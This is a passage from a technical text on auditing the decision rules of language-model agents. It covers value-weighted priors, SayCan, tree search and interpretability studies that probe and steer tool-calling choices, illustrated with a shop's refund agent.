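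Projection rules are harder to spot in a log. Suppose the model proposes asking the customer for a photo of the cracked kettle, and the rule picks the tool whose name is closest in meaning, `escalate`. The log contains a valid call and no error. Unless the harness also saved the original text, an auditor would conclude that the model had proposed handing over the conversation. A harness that rejects malformed calls avoids this problem.

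### How a prior and a value combine

The *value* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on. A designer who trusts neither the prior nor the values completely can look for a policy $\pi$ that scores well on value but stays close to the prior $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

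KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the prior.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}$$

Substituting this into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearranging shows that the quantity to maximise equals

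$$\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{Q/\alpha}$. When the prior is the model's own distribution, this is the earlier weighting formula with $w(a,s)=e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$.

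Suppose the refund agent's prior is 0.9 for refunding at once and 0.1 for looking up the order, and the actions' values are 1 and 2, respectively. With $\alpha=1$, the two products are $0.9e^{1}\approx2.45$ and $0.1e^{2}\approx0.74$, so the agent takes the worse action about 77% of the time. With $\alpha=0.25$, that falls to about 14%. The two actions are equally likely at $\alpha=1/\ln 9\approx0.46$, where the value advantage cancels the nine-to-one prior.

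If looking up the order had a prior of zero, its prior times its value would also be zero, so the agent would never do it, even if the value were a million. A prior that contains zeros is therefore partly a hard restriction.

The prior's influence depends on both $\alpha$ and the scale of the values. Doubling every value has the same effect as halving $\alpha$, so an auditor can't judge how strongly the prior counts from a configuration file that records only "alpha = 0.25".

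### SayCan's skills and hand-set numbers

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system of this kind that controlled a kitchen robot. Given an instruction such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model scored each skill in a list, such as "find a sponge", by how likely it was as the next step. A separate *affordance* function estimated the chance that the robot could complete the skill from where it stood. The system multiplied the two numbers, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product. The system then added that skill to the text and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

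This is the prior-times-value rule with $\alpha=1$ and the log probability of success as the value, except that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action instead of sampling one.

The language model supplied the preferences, but people wrote the list of skills and their labels, and set several of the affordances by hand. They always gave putting an object down 1.0, reasoning that the language model's preferences already placed it after picking something up. They gave "done" 0.1 so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible. For picking things up, a trained network estimated the affordance, and the team rescaled it so that anything up to 0.2 became 0, which ruled the object out, and anything from 0.5 up became 1. The navigation affordance was meant to depend on distance, but the printed formula omits distance and always gives 1. This is probably a misprint, but an auditor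 would have to read the code to be sure.

An affordance value set by an engineer can decide what the robot does. Suppose the model gives "done" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.2, and their affordances are 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.10, so the robot picks up the sponge. If the engineer had set the affordance of "done" to 0.2, its product would be 0.12 and the robot would stop.

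In a mock kitchen, the full system planned 84% of 101 instructions correctly, compared with 67% using the language model's scores alone. When the model wrote its plan freely and a projection rule replaced each step with the most similar skill, 74% of the plans were correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap, but it could explain the 10-point gap if we treat the runs as independent samples. The affordances mattered most in eleven tasks that tested whether the plan fitted the current state of the robot and the room. The full system planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% using the scores alone and 36% using projection.

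Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the full system's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. They could divide the errors this way because the system kept the two scores separate.

### Learned values and sampled priors

SayCan's affordances concern whether the next skill will succeed, not whether it leads towards the goal. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used values that cover the rest of the task, learned by reinforcement learning, and left the language model unchanged. At each step their main method works as follows:

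1. The language model generates $k$ pieces of free text, usually five.
2. A simple projection rule maps each one to an executable action.
3. A value network scores these candidates.
4. The agent samples one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$.

The last step omits the prior because the prior has already determined which candidates are present and how often. Yan and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the prior-times-value formula as $k$ grows without limit, but with five candidates the two can differ widely. In the refund example, looking up the order has a prior of 0.1, so it is missing from all five samples 59% of the time. At $\alpha=0.25$ the agent would look up the order in about 39% of cases, compared with 86% under the formula, and no choice of $\alpha$ could raise the agent's rate above 41%.

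Yan and colleagues' tests included ALFWorld, the household-chore game from the ReAct experiments, which can offer up to 50 actions at a time. The only reward was 1 for finishing the chore, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.01. At that setting, a value advantage of 0.022 cancels a nine-to-one prior. The values therefore almost entirely determined the choice among the candidate actions, and the prior served mainly to shortlist them.

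The model's shortlist of actions improved an offline method, which learned from a fixed set of recorded moves. On one type of chore, putting an object in a given place, the method scored 0.03 when it considered every action and 0.80 when it considered only the shortlist. In a cooking game, it needed more than 12,000 recorded moves to learn to deliver a salad without the shortlist, and about 1,000 with it.

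Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a prior from the same small model, Qwen1.5-7B, without using a value network. With free text and projection, the agent completed 19% of the object-placing chores. When they instead used the model's scores to calculate a probability for every permitted action, the agent completed none.

This seems to show that a model proposes actions better than it ranks them, but the scoring formula may be to blame. As printed, it is

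$$\frac{e^{p(a\mid s)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{p(a'\mid s)}}$$

where $p(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model generates the text of action $a$. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, its exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72. With 50 permitted actions, even one that the model was certain about would get only 5% of the probability. If the code matches the formula, the agent chose almost at random. Dividing each $p$ by their sum would have preserved the model's preferences.

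Scoring whole actions also tends to give long names lower scores than short ones, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *DORA Explorer* (2026) instead uses the average log-probability per token, with a penalty for uneven scores. A multiplier then sets how strongly the agent favours the top action. The rescaled scores differ by at most 1, so with a multiplier of 1 the best action would again be at most 2.72 times as likely as the worst. Here, though, a designer can raise that limit by raising the multiplier.

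Projection carries its own risk, because when the model proposes an action that isn't permitted, what the agent does next depends on a rule that a person wrote. Yan and colleagues print five of the model's outputs for the task of putting a cellphone on an armchair. Two begin with "look", which was permitted. The other three propose taking a CD or opening a drawer, neither of which was permitted at that moment.

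### Successors

Querying a language model at every step is slow, so Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, store the model's priors and reuse them when a new state resembles an old one. They report 3.8 to 4.7 times fewer queries while keeping 96% to 98% of the performance achieved without a cache. These are the preprint's own figures, and some are inconsistent. Success on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, is 95.6% in one table and 94.2% in another for what appears to be the same method.

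This system uses more human input than its name suggests. People write the projection rule and provide five expert demonstrations for each task. When the state is a list of numbers, as in simulated walking, they also describe 200 to 300 example states in words.

The cache affects the decision rule as well as the cost. Shihab and colleagues replace $\alpha$ with a temperature that depends on the cache's hit rate $h$, the share of states for which it already holds a prior:

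$$\tau=0.8\,e^{-2h}$$

With an empty cache, $\tau$ is 0.8, and the refund agent in the example would take the worse action 72% of the time. At a hit rate of 80%, which is typical of their experiments, $\tau$ is 0.16, and the agent would take the worse action 2% of the time. The prior and the values are the same in both cases. An auditor could not reproduce a decision without knowing the hit rate at the time it was made.

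Reuse can also apply a prior to the wrong case. A complaint about a kettle delivered 12 days ago reads much like one about a kettle delivered 45 days ago, but only the first qualifies for a refund. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that caching works less well when similar states call for different actions, and that stored priors can go stale. The log should therefore record the state for which the model originally produced the prior.

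In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025), the agent receives the language model's suggestion as one more observation and learns when to follow it, rather than using a fixed formula. In three BabyAI environments, the suggestions helped more as the tasks got harder. The agent is harder to audit, however, because how much it relies on the suggestions is encoded in its weights and there is no $\alpha$ to change. The auditor can only alter the suggestions and see what the agent does.

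The term "posterior sampling" refers to two different methods. Yan and Shihab use it to mean drawing an action from a prior that the values have reweighted. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, use it for an older algorithm that draws a hypothesis about the whole environment and acts on it for an episode. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) explains that in the language-model version, the hypothesis is a piece of text, and the model revises its summary of what it knows after each episode. For the refund agent, the hypothesis might be "this shop never deducts shipping". An auditor needs to see the sampled text, because an action that looks like a mistake may be sensible if the hypothesis is true.

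### Hand-written scores in tree search

Some agents look several steps ahead before they act. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced one such method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). The language model proposes actions, and the same model, with a different prompt, predicts the state that each action would lead to. The results form a tree of possible plans. *Monte Carlo tree search* repeatedly follows a promising branch, extends it, simulates how it might end, and uses the rewards to update the values along that branch. At each state it follows the action with the highest

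$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the state that the action leads to, and $w$ sets how much the search favours branches it has seldom tried.

People design part of the rewards used in this search. Hao and colleagues list four components: the likelihood of the action according to the model, the agreement among the model's repeated predictions of the next state, its answer when asked whether the step is correct, and task-specific heuristics. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, they used the action's likelihood and a hand-written score that rises with the number of goal conditions met. Code based on the puzzle's rules generated the valid actions. On problems of two to six steps, the search, score and action list together solved 64% on average, while a model that reasoned in a single pass solved almost none.

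Scoring a state by how many goal conditions it meets can mislead a search. Suppose the goal is red on blue and blue on yellow, and red is already on blue while yellow stands alone. The agent has to take red off before it can move blue, so the only useful first move lowers the score from one to zero. A search that looks far enough ahead will still find the solution, but one with a small budget may not.

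The way the scores combine also matters. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives RAP's reward as a weighted product, $r_1^{\alpha}\,r_2^{1-\alpha}$, where this $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two scores. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes $r_1$ as the action's log-probability, which is negative unless the model is certain. A fractional power of a negative number is not a real number, so the program must convert $r_1$ first or combine the scores in another way. An auditor should get the formula from the code. If it is a product, a task score of zero makes the reward zero, whatever the model preferred.

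These scores resemble the rewards used in training, but they affect the agent only while it is choosing an action. If the developers delete one, it has no effect from the next decision on.

A more recent system, *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), uses the language model only at the start of the search. It trains a separate world model to predict what actions lead to and which are worth trying. At the current state, it averages the world model's preferences equally with the language model's. Deeper in the tree, it uses only the world model's preferences, because the imagined states there are lists of numbers with no text for a language model to read.

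If the language model gives an action 0 and the world model gives it 0.8, multiplying the scores gives 0, but averaging them gives 0.4, so the search can still explore the action. In the text games that Xiong and colleagues tested, however, both models chose from a list of valid actions that the game supplied, and averaging cannot restore an action missing from that list.

### Auditing the decision rule

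An auditor cannot tell from the final action alone whether the prior or the value was responsible for it. The harness should save the prior and value for every candidate, along with the final choice, $\alpha$, the permitted list, and the model's text before projection. Xiong and colleagues give an example of what these records can reveal. An agent kept walking north into a closet and back. The world model still favoured north, while the language model put most of its probability on west, the way out.

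With these records, an auditor can recompute each decision with other settings. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, where the prior favours $a$ and the values favour $b$, the preference switches at

$$\alpha_{\text{switch}}=\frac{Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)}{\ln\big(\pi_0(a\mid s)/\pi_0(b\mid s)\big)}$$

In the refund example this is 0.46. If the shop runs its agent at $\alpha=0.45$, a slight change in the values would reverse the preference, so the auditor should report the decision as fragile. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the prior could be badly wrong without much effect on this choice, provided both actions are among the candidates.

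Replacing the prior with a uniform one measures the original prior's total influence. In the example, the worse action's share falls from 77% to 27% at $\alpha=1$, but only from 14% to 2% at $\alpha=0.25$. With dozens of actions, a uniform prior also gives more probability to many useless ones, so even a mediocre prior may look good by comparison. Shuffling the prior's probabilities among the actions is a useful extra control, like the sham plans in the previous section, because the shuffled prior is as concentrated as the original but contains no knowledge of the task.

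In a related test, Yan and colleagues kept the value network fixed and changed the model that proposed actions. With five candidates per step, the agent completed 35% of the training chores using proposals from a 4-billion-parameter model, 62% with the 7-billion-parameter model that had supplied proposals in training, and 77% with a 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model completed none of the chores by itself. Better proposals therefore helped, but the value network contributed a great deal even when the proposals were poor.

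None of these tests reveals a good action that never became a candidate. For that, the auditor needs cases in which experts or a simulator have identified a good action, and must check whether it survives each stage. Suppose there are 200 such cases. The good action is on the permitted list in 190 of them, the model proposes it in 150 of those, the projection rule preserves it in 141, and the agent chooses it in 120. Of the 80 failures, 59 happened before the agent compared any values, so adjusting $\alpha$ could not have prevented them. The ten cases lost to the list need a change in the rules, unless the list excludes the action for safety. The 40 cases in which the model did not propose the action need more samples or a better prompt, and the nine lost in projection need a code fix.

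### When a prior is worth its bias

A prior is most useful when there are many possible actions, most of them are pointless, and the agent has too little experience to estimate their values well. It can also protect the agent from errors in those values. When Yan and colleagues raised the number of candidate actions from 5 to 10, success on the training chores rose from 62% to 77%, but at 15 it fell back to 65%. They suggest that the longer shortlist included actions that were absent from the value network's training, so its estimates for them were poor. But there were fewer than 30 chores, so the drop amounts to about three of them and could be chance.

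Whether to trust the prior or the values depends on which is right when they disagree. In the refund example, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 raises the average result from 1.23 to 1.86 if the values are correct, but lowers it from 1.77 to 1.14 if they are swapped. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lower $\alpha$ is better on average if the values rank the two actions correctly more than half the time.

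The shop can check this by collecting cases where the prior and the values favour different actions, trying both actions in a simulated shop, and counting how often each does better. It should weight each result by its consequences, because mistakes are rarely equally serious. An unnecessary lookup takes a second, while a mistaken refund costs £38. If a mistake is serious enough, a hard restriction is safer than a soft prior, which still allows the action some of the time.

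The answer can also change as the agent learns. Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed language model with one they retrained alongside the world model. The fixed one helped early in training, especially in a large dungeon game, but its performance later levelled off below that of the retrained version, even in a simpler detective game. They ran the fixed version only once per game, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A team that keeps its prior fixed while the values improve should repeat the disagreement test periodically, and lower $\alpha$ when the actions favoured by the values start to do better than those favoured by the prior.

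## Reading tool decisions inside the model

An explicit prior is a set of numbers that an auditor can read and change. Most harnesses contain no such numbers, so an agent's preference for calling a tool, or for one tool over another, arises inside the model as it processes the prompt. Editing part of the prompt shows how much that part changes the outcome. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out how it has that effect.

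### Probing, patching and steering

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, processes text in 36 layers. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform the information already in the activation. After the final layer, the model converts the last prompt token's activation into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token, and these logits determine the tokens' probabilities.

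*Probing* means training a simple classifier to predict something from activations, such as whether a request needs a tool. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect that a customer writes formally even if this has no effect on which tool the agent calls.

*Activation patching* tests whether information in an activation affects the model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run ends like the first, the activation carries enough information about how the runs differ to change the outcome. The activation also contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the test doesn't show where the model computed that information.

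*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. The vector is often the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts. If one fixed vector changes the model's behaviour on many prompts, researchers can use it to control that behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction itself. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a decision, so researchers also try random vectors of the same length.

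### One verb and one vector

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to the decision whether to call a tool. Qwen3-8B begins a tool call with a special token, the call marker. With reasoning turned off, the decision depends on whether the call marker is the most probable first token.

Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb. The model had one tool, `write_file`. It called the tool when asked to "save" a function in a file, but answered in text when asked to "explore" the same function. Add, build, complete and write also led to calls, while discuss, inspect, review and study led to text. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the decision, using 300 to study the mechanism and 200 to test it. Because of this selection, the pairs don't measure how often changing a verb changes the decision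 in general.

Patching located the decision at layer 24. When the researchers copied the activation at the last prompt token from a "save" type of run into its "explore" partner, the model called the tool in every test. They then averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 pairs:

$$\mu_\Delta=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big(h(x_i^{\text{call}})-h(x_i^{\text{text}})\big)$$

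Here $h$ is the layer-24 activation at the last prompt token, and $x_i^{\text{call}}$ and $x_i^{\text{text}}$ are the two requests in pair $i$. Adding $\mu_\Delta$ on the held-out text requests raised the share of calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the held-out call requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%. Adding it raised the call marker's logit by 7.39, slightly more than the original difference of 7.17 between the two kinds of request.

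The vector also worked outside coding. With its length readjusted for each new task, it controlled every held-out decision about searching the web, querying a database and sending email. The hardest test used telecom conversations from *τ²-bench*, with 16 to 43 tools and prompts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, and the researchers did not readjust the vector. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls and induced none.

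The vector controls every decision in a short prompt but has only partial control in a long conversation, where subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the telecom calls. The subtraction also made calls less likely where it did not prevent them, lowering the call marker's logit by 5.55 on average across the tested points.

Random vectors sometimes had large effects. In one check at layer 24, a random vector induced tool calls on 18.7% of the text requests, although random vectors at the neighbouring layers induced almost none. Another test used requests without an instruction verb, such as "Is it true that …?". Subtracting the fitted vector at 1.5 times the usual strength stopped every call in Qwen3.5-9B, but subtracting a random vector at that strength also stopped 73.8% of them. An auditor should therefore try many random vectors at the same layer and strength as the fitted vector.

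Gong and colleagues repeated the study on six other open models from three families, with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Patching induced calls on at least 93.5% of text requests in every model. Results with the fitted vectors varied more, with a success rate on the web, database and email tasks of 43% for IBM's Granite-3.3-8B and at least 87% for the other models. For two models, the researchers fitted the vector on telecom conversations from *τ²-bench* instead of coding requests, so their success on that benchmark is weaker evidence of transfer.

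### Which part of the prompt produces the call

Gong and colleagues also removed parts of Qwen3-8B's system prompt and measured the probability of the call marker. The prompt consists of role instructions, the schema of the one tool, and a format template for calls. The neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process", and the analysis requests used verbs such as "discuss".

| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | Analysis request | Difference |
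|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.85 |
| Role instructions, filler as long as the schema, format template | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Role instructions, tool schema | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the format template creates a prior towards calling tools and that the tool schema makes calling depend on the request. The results support a narrower version of the first claim.

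The researchers measured the probability of one marker token, and the template is the part of the prompt that prescribes it. Without the template, the model might still try to call the tool by writing plain JSON or a block of code, which the researchers would count as no call. The near-zero result therefore shows that the model stops using the marker, but not that it stops trying to use the tool.

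The result for the template alone has a similar problem. That prompt lists no tools, yet the model opens a call almost every time, even when asked to discuss some code. This is a strong tendency to write the marker, and it can't reflect a judgement that a tool would help.

Training also contributes to this preference. Qwen3's developers trained it to call tools in this format, so a few lines of template may trigger a behavior it has already learned. The same lines might have little effect on a model that was not trained on the marker. Removing the template therefore shows that the effect depends on the template, but not how much the template and the training each contribute.

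An auditor could separate the two by replacing the marker in the template with an invented one and measuring its probability. If the invented marker is as probable as the original, the model is mostly following the written instruction. If it is much less probable, the effect depends heavily on the trained marker. The auditor should also generate complete responses without the template and count attempts to call a tool in any format.

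The preference also depends on the input. With the full prompt, the model never opened a tool call for a greeting, an empty message or an unrelated question. It opened one for 32.3% of coding tasks with no verb and 86.7% of tasks with a neutral verb.

The second claim, about the schema, has better support. Adding the schema to the role instructions and template increased the difference between neutral and analysis requests from 0.54 to 0.85, while filler of the same length increased it only to 0.58, so most of the increase comes from the schema's content. But the role instructions had a larger effect, raising the difference from 0.005 to 0.54 when added to the template. The published results omit one of the eight combinations, the schema with the template alone, so they don't show whether the schema could make tool calling depend on the request without the role instructions.

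Another experiment changed the available tool along with the verb:

| Request | With `write_file` | With `submit_review` |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

The word "review" discourages a tool call only when the tool can't carry out a review. So to find out whether the word "check" in its system prompt makes the agent look up orders more often, the shop has to test the word with its real tool list.

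### Features that hold back a call

Gong and colleagues then asked how the verb produces the difference at layer 24. They used *transcoders*, networks that imitate a feed-forward block with a large set of features, each adding a fixed vector to the activation when active. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to $\mu_\Delta$ as those more active on requests to act. Most of the strongest features pushed against the tool call. One was associated with words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

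On this account, the prompt prepares the model to call a tool, and a verb like "discuss" suppresses the call. To test this, the researchers switched off the five strongest suppressing features and left the request unchanged. The model then called the tool on 25.5% of analysis requests, up from 3.0%. With random features from the same layers switched off instead, the rate was 2.5%. Switching off the five features closed only 9% of the gap between the two kinds of request along $\mu_\Delta$, so most of the suppression has other sources. The analysis side also contributed more in the other six models, by factors of 1.3 to 3.3.

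If an agent fails to call a tool, an auditor should therefore check for text that makes the call seem unnecessary, as well as for a lack of text encouraging it. Suppose the shop adds a sentence to its prompt saying that customers usually give accurate delivery dates. The sentence doesn't mention `lookup_order`, but it could lead the agent to skip the lookup.

### Steering the choice of tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model picks once it has begun a call. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests that need it. They call the result a tool vector. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a scaled difference between the two vectors:

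$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha(\bar h_b-\bar h_a)$$

In the main experiment, the models chose among 15 tools, and the researchers steered the last layer with $\alpha = 0.7$. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of tools on requests they had not used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs.

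Many attempts failed because a change at the last layer affects only the first token the model generates, and four of the tool names began with `get`. When the researchers steered a weather request towards `get_news`, the model generated `get`, as it would have done anyway, and then completed the name as `get_weather`. This limits the possible switches to about 165 of the 210, and the strongest models reached 163.

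The last-layer result is weak evidence about how a model chooses, because steering there could work just by raising the score of the tool's name. Wu and colleagues built a second vector from the weights that convert activations into scores for the names, and at the last layer it worked at least as well as the steering vector. After they removed the part of the steering vector that directly raises or lowers the names' scores, the remainder switched at most 2 of the 210 pairs.

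Steering in the middle layers gives better evidence, because 92% to 100% of the switches remained after the same removal. The vector must therefore have affected something that later layers use to choose the name. Middle-layer steering switched fewer pairs than last-layer steering, however: 92 of 210 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, 125 in Qwen 3 4B and 53 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering was least reliable for tools that do nearly the same thing. It never switched a call from `send_email` to `send_message` in any of the three models tested, because the two tools' vectors were nearly parallel. On real APIs grouped by subject, it usually moved the call to the right group, such as finance, but reached the right API only 23% to 37% of the time. It did better on a benchmark with ten similar candidates per request, switching 64% to 68% of calls. The wording of a description can most easily decide an agent's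 choice when tools are near-duplicates, so tool vectors are least informative for some of the choices an auditor most needs to explain.

### Why a readable label proves little

Wu and colleagues also used the tool vectors as a probe. For each new request, they predicted the tool whose vector was closest to the request's activation. On the Berkeley leaderboard, this identified the right tool 53% to 74% of the time in three models trained to follow instructions.

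A sentence encoder, a small program that converts a text into numbers representing its meaning, identified the right tool 81% of the time on the same task. It received only the user's request, with no tool list and no access to the language model. So the activations may reveal the right tool just because they represent the topic of the request. For example, in Gemma 3 4B before instruction training, the probe found the right tool 75% of the time, although the model wrote the right call only 3% of the time.

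An auditor could make the same mistake with the refund agent. A probe trained to detect that the agent is about to issue a refund might instead learn to recognise complaints about damaged goods, regardless of what the agent does next. Training the same kind of classifier on the customer's message alone gives a baseline. The auditor should also test the probe on similar complaints that led to different tool calls.

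Wu and colleagues have some evidence that their vectors capture more than the topic. In the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, where every tool concerns the same topic, a probe predicted the next call better than controls with shuffled labels. Steering between airline tools switched 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B.

Gong and colleagues' results also show that a probe can read a distinction many layers before an activation has full control over the decision. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could distinguish the two kinds of verb as early as layer 1, but the activation at the last prompt token gained full control only around layer 24. The probe's early success shows that the model represented the verb, which is unsurprising.

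### Warning of a wrong call

Even if a probe detects only the topic, it may help predict mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that a call is more likely to be wrong when the activation is about equally close to two tool vectors. They measured this signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

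The signal's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, made 20 wrong calls and 475 correct ones, which gives 9,500 possible pairs of one wrong and one correct call. An AUROC of 0.76 means the wrong call looked riskier in about 7,200 of those pairs. The estimates are imprecise because the four models made only 13 to 61 errors each. Wu and colleagues did not set a threshold for blocking a call.

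A harness can also compute a warning from output probabilities, without access to activations. Comparing the probabilities of the complete tool names worked about as well as comparing tool vectors, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.88 on the two Gemma models, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for the vectors. However, scoring every name took more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while comparing tool vectors added almost no time.

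A warning also should not trigger an automatic correction. In 20 airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's call with the tool the probe predicted. Depending on the model, the change in success rate ranged from a 5-percentage-point gain to a 30-point loss.

### The gap between needing a tool and calling it

Whether an agent needs a tool depends partly on the model, since a strong model can multiply two numbers that a weaker one gets wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need separately for each model. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether the model called the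 tool.

Four small models either called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when necessary on only 3.5%. Llama 3.2 3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0%. It called the calculator slightly more often on problems it could solve alone (31%) than on those it could not (25%).

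Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The need probe worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, while the call probe worked well on both. At the last prompt token in the late layers, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. In most cases of disagreement, the need probe was right but the model's action did not match it. The researchers call this failure to act on a recognised need for a tool a *knowing-doing gap*.

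"Knowing" may be too strong a word. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, and long arithmetic expressions are harder and easy to recognise. The probe may have learned to detect long expressions even if the model never used their length to judge its own ability. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic difficulty is visible on the surface of a problem, which may explain why the probe did worse on factual questions. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question, like Wu and colleagues' sentence encoder, would show how much the activations add.

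The perpendicular directions are also weak evidence about the cause. If a model's calls have little to do with its needs, the best predictor of its calls will tend to differ from the best predictor of its needs. The geometry may therefore only reflect the mismatch between calls and needs already seen in the model's behaviour.

The researchers also used the probe for need to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking the call otherwise. This reduced disagreement on held-out questions in both models they tried. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the rates for a cruder rule, never calling the tool, calculated from the full datasets.

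| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe's largest improvement is on arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, but most of that gain is possible without a probe because the model rarely needs the calculator. On arithmetic with Llama, the probe clearly helps. These rates measure how often tool decisions match the definition of need, not how often answers are correct, and an unnecessary calculator call does little harm.

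For the refund agent, whether the model could answer without a tool is often the wrong test of whether it needs to call one. The shop requires a lookup before every refund, even if the model could guess the delivery date correctly every time. An auditor who used only this test would count some required calls as mistakes.

### Corrections that break other decisions

When a model has only two possible actions, moving it away from the wrong one always moves it to the right one, but agents usually have more options. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studied models that could call a tool, answer directly, ask for clarification or decline. Steering such a model away from an unjustified call might lead it to ask a pointless question when it should have declined.

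The method trains a classifier on activations to recognise specific kinds of error and steers the model only when the classifier detects one. Steering stopped 52 of 87 tool calls that Qwen3-8B made when it should have declined. The model then declined in 38 cases and chose another wrong action in 14. An alternative method that adjusted the output scores gave nearly the same net gain, but 64% of the decisions it changed ended at the right action, compared with 73% for steering.

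Steering can also make correct decisions wrong. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier fired on 93 correct decisions, and steering broke 52 of them. Steering also corrected about 107 wrong decisions, for a net gain of 55. If the new errors were mistaken refunds and the corrections only removed unnecessary questions, the shop would be worse off.

In their later experiments, Li and Li fixed the settings in advance and compared each steering vector with 59 random ones of the same strength. No random vector matched the fitted one in any of three models, which gives a p-value of 1/60, or 0.017. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, but this test does not measure the damage to correct decisions. Li and Li did not claim a repair for two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, because the share of moved decisions that reached the right action was too uncertain. They could not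 show for any of the three models that the damage to the correct decisions the classifier touched stayed within an acceptable limit.

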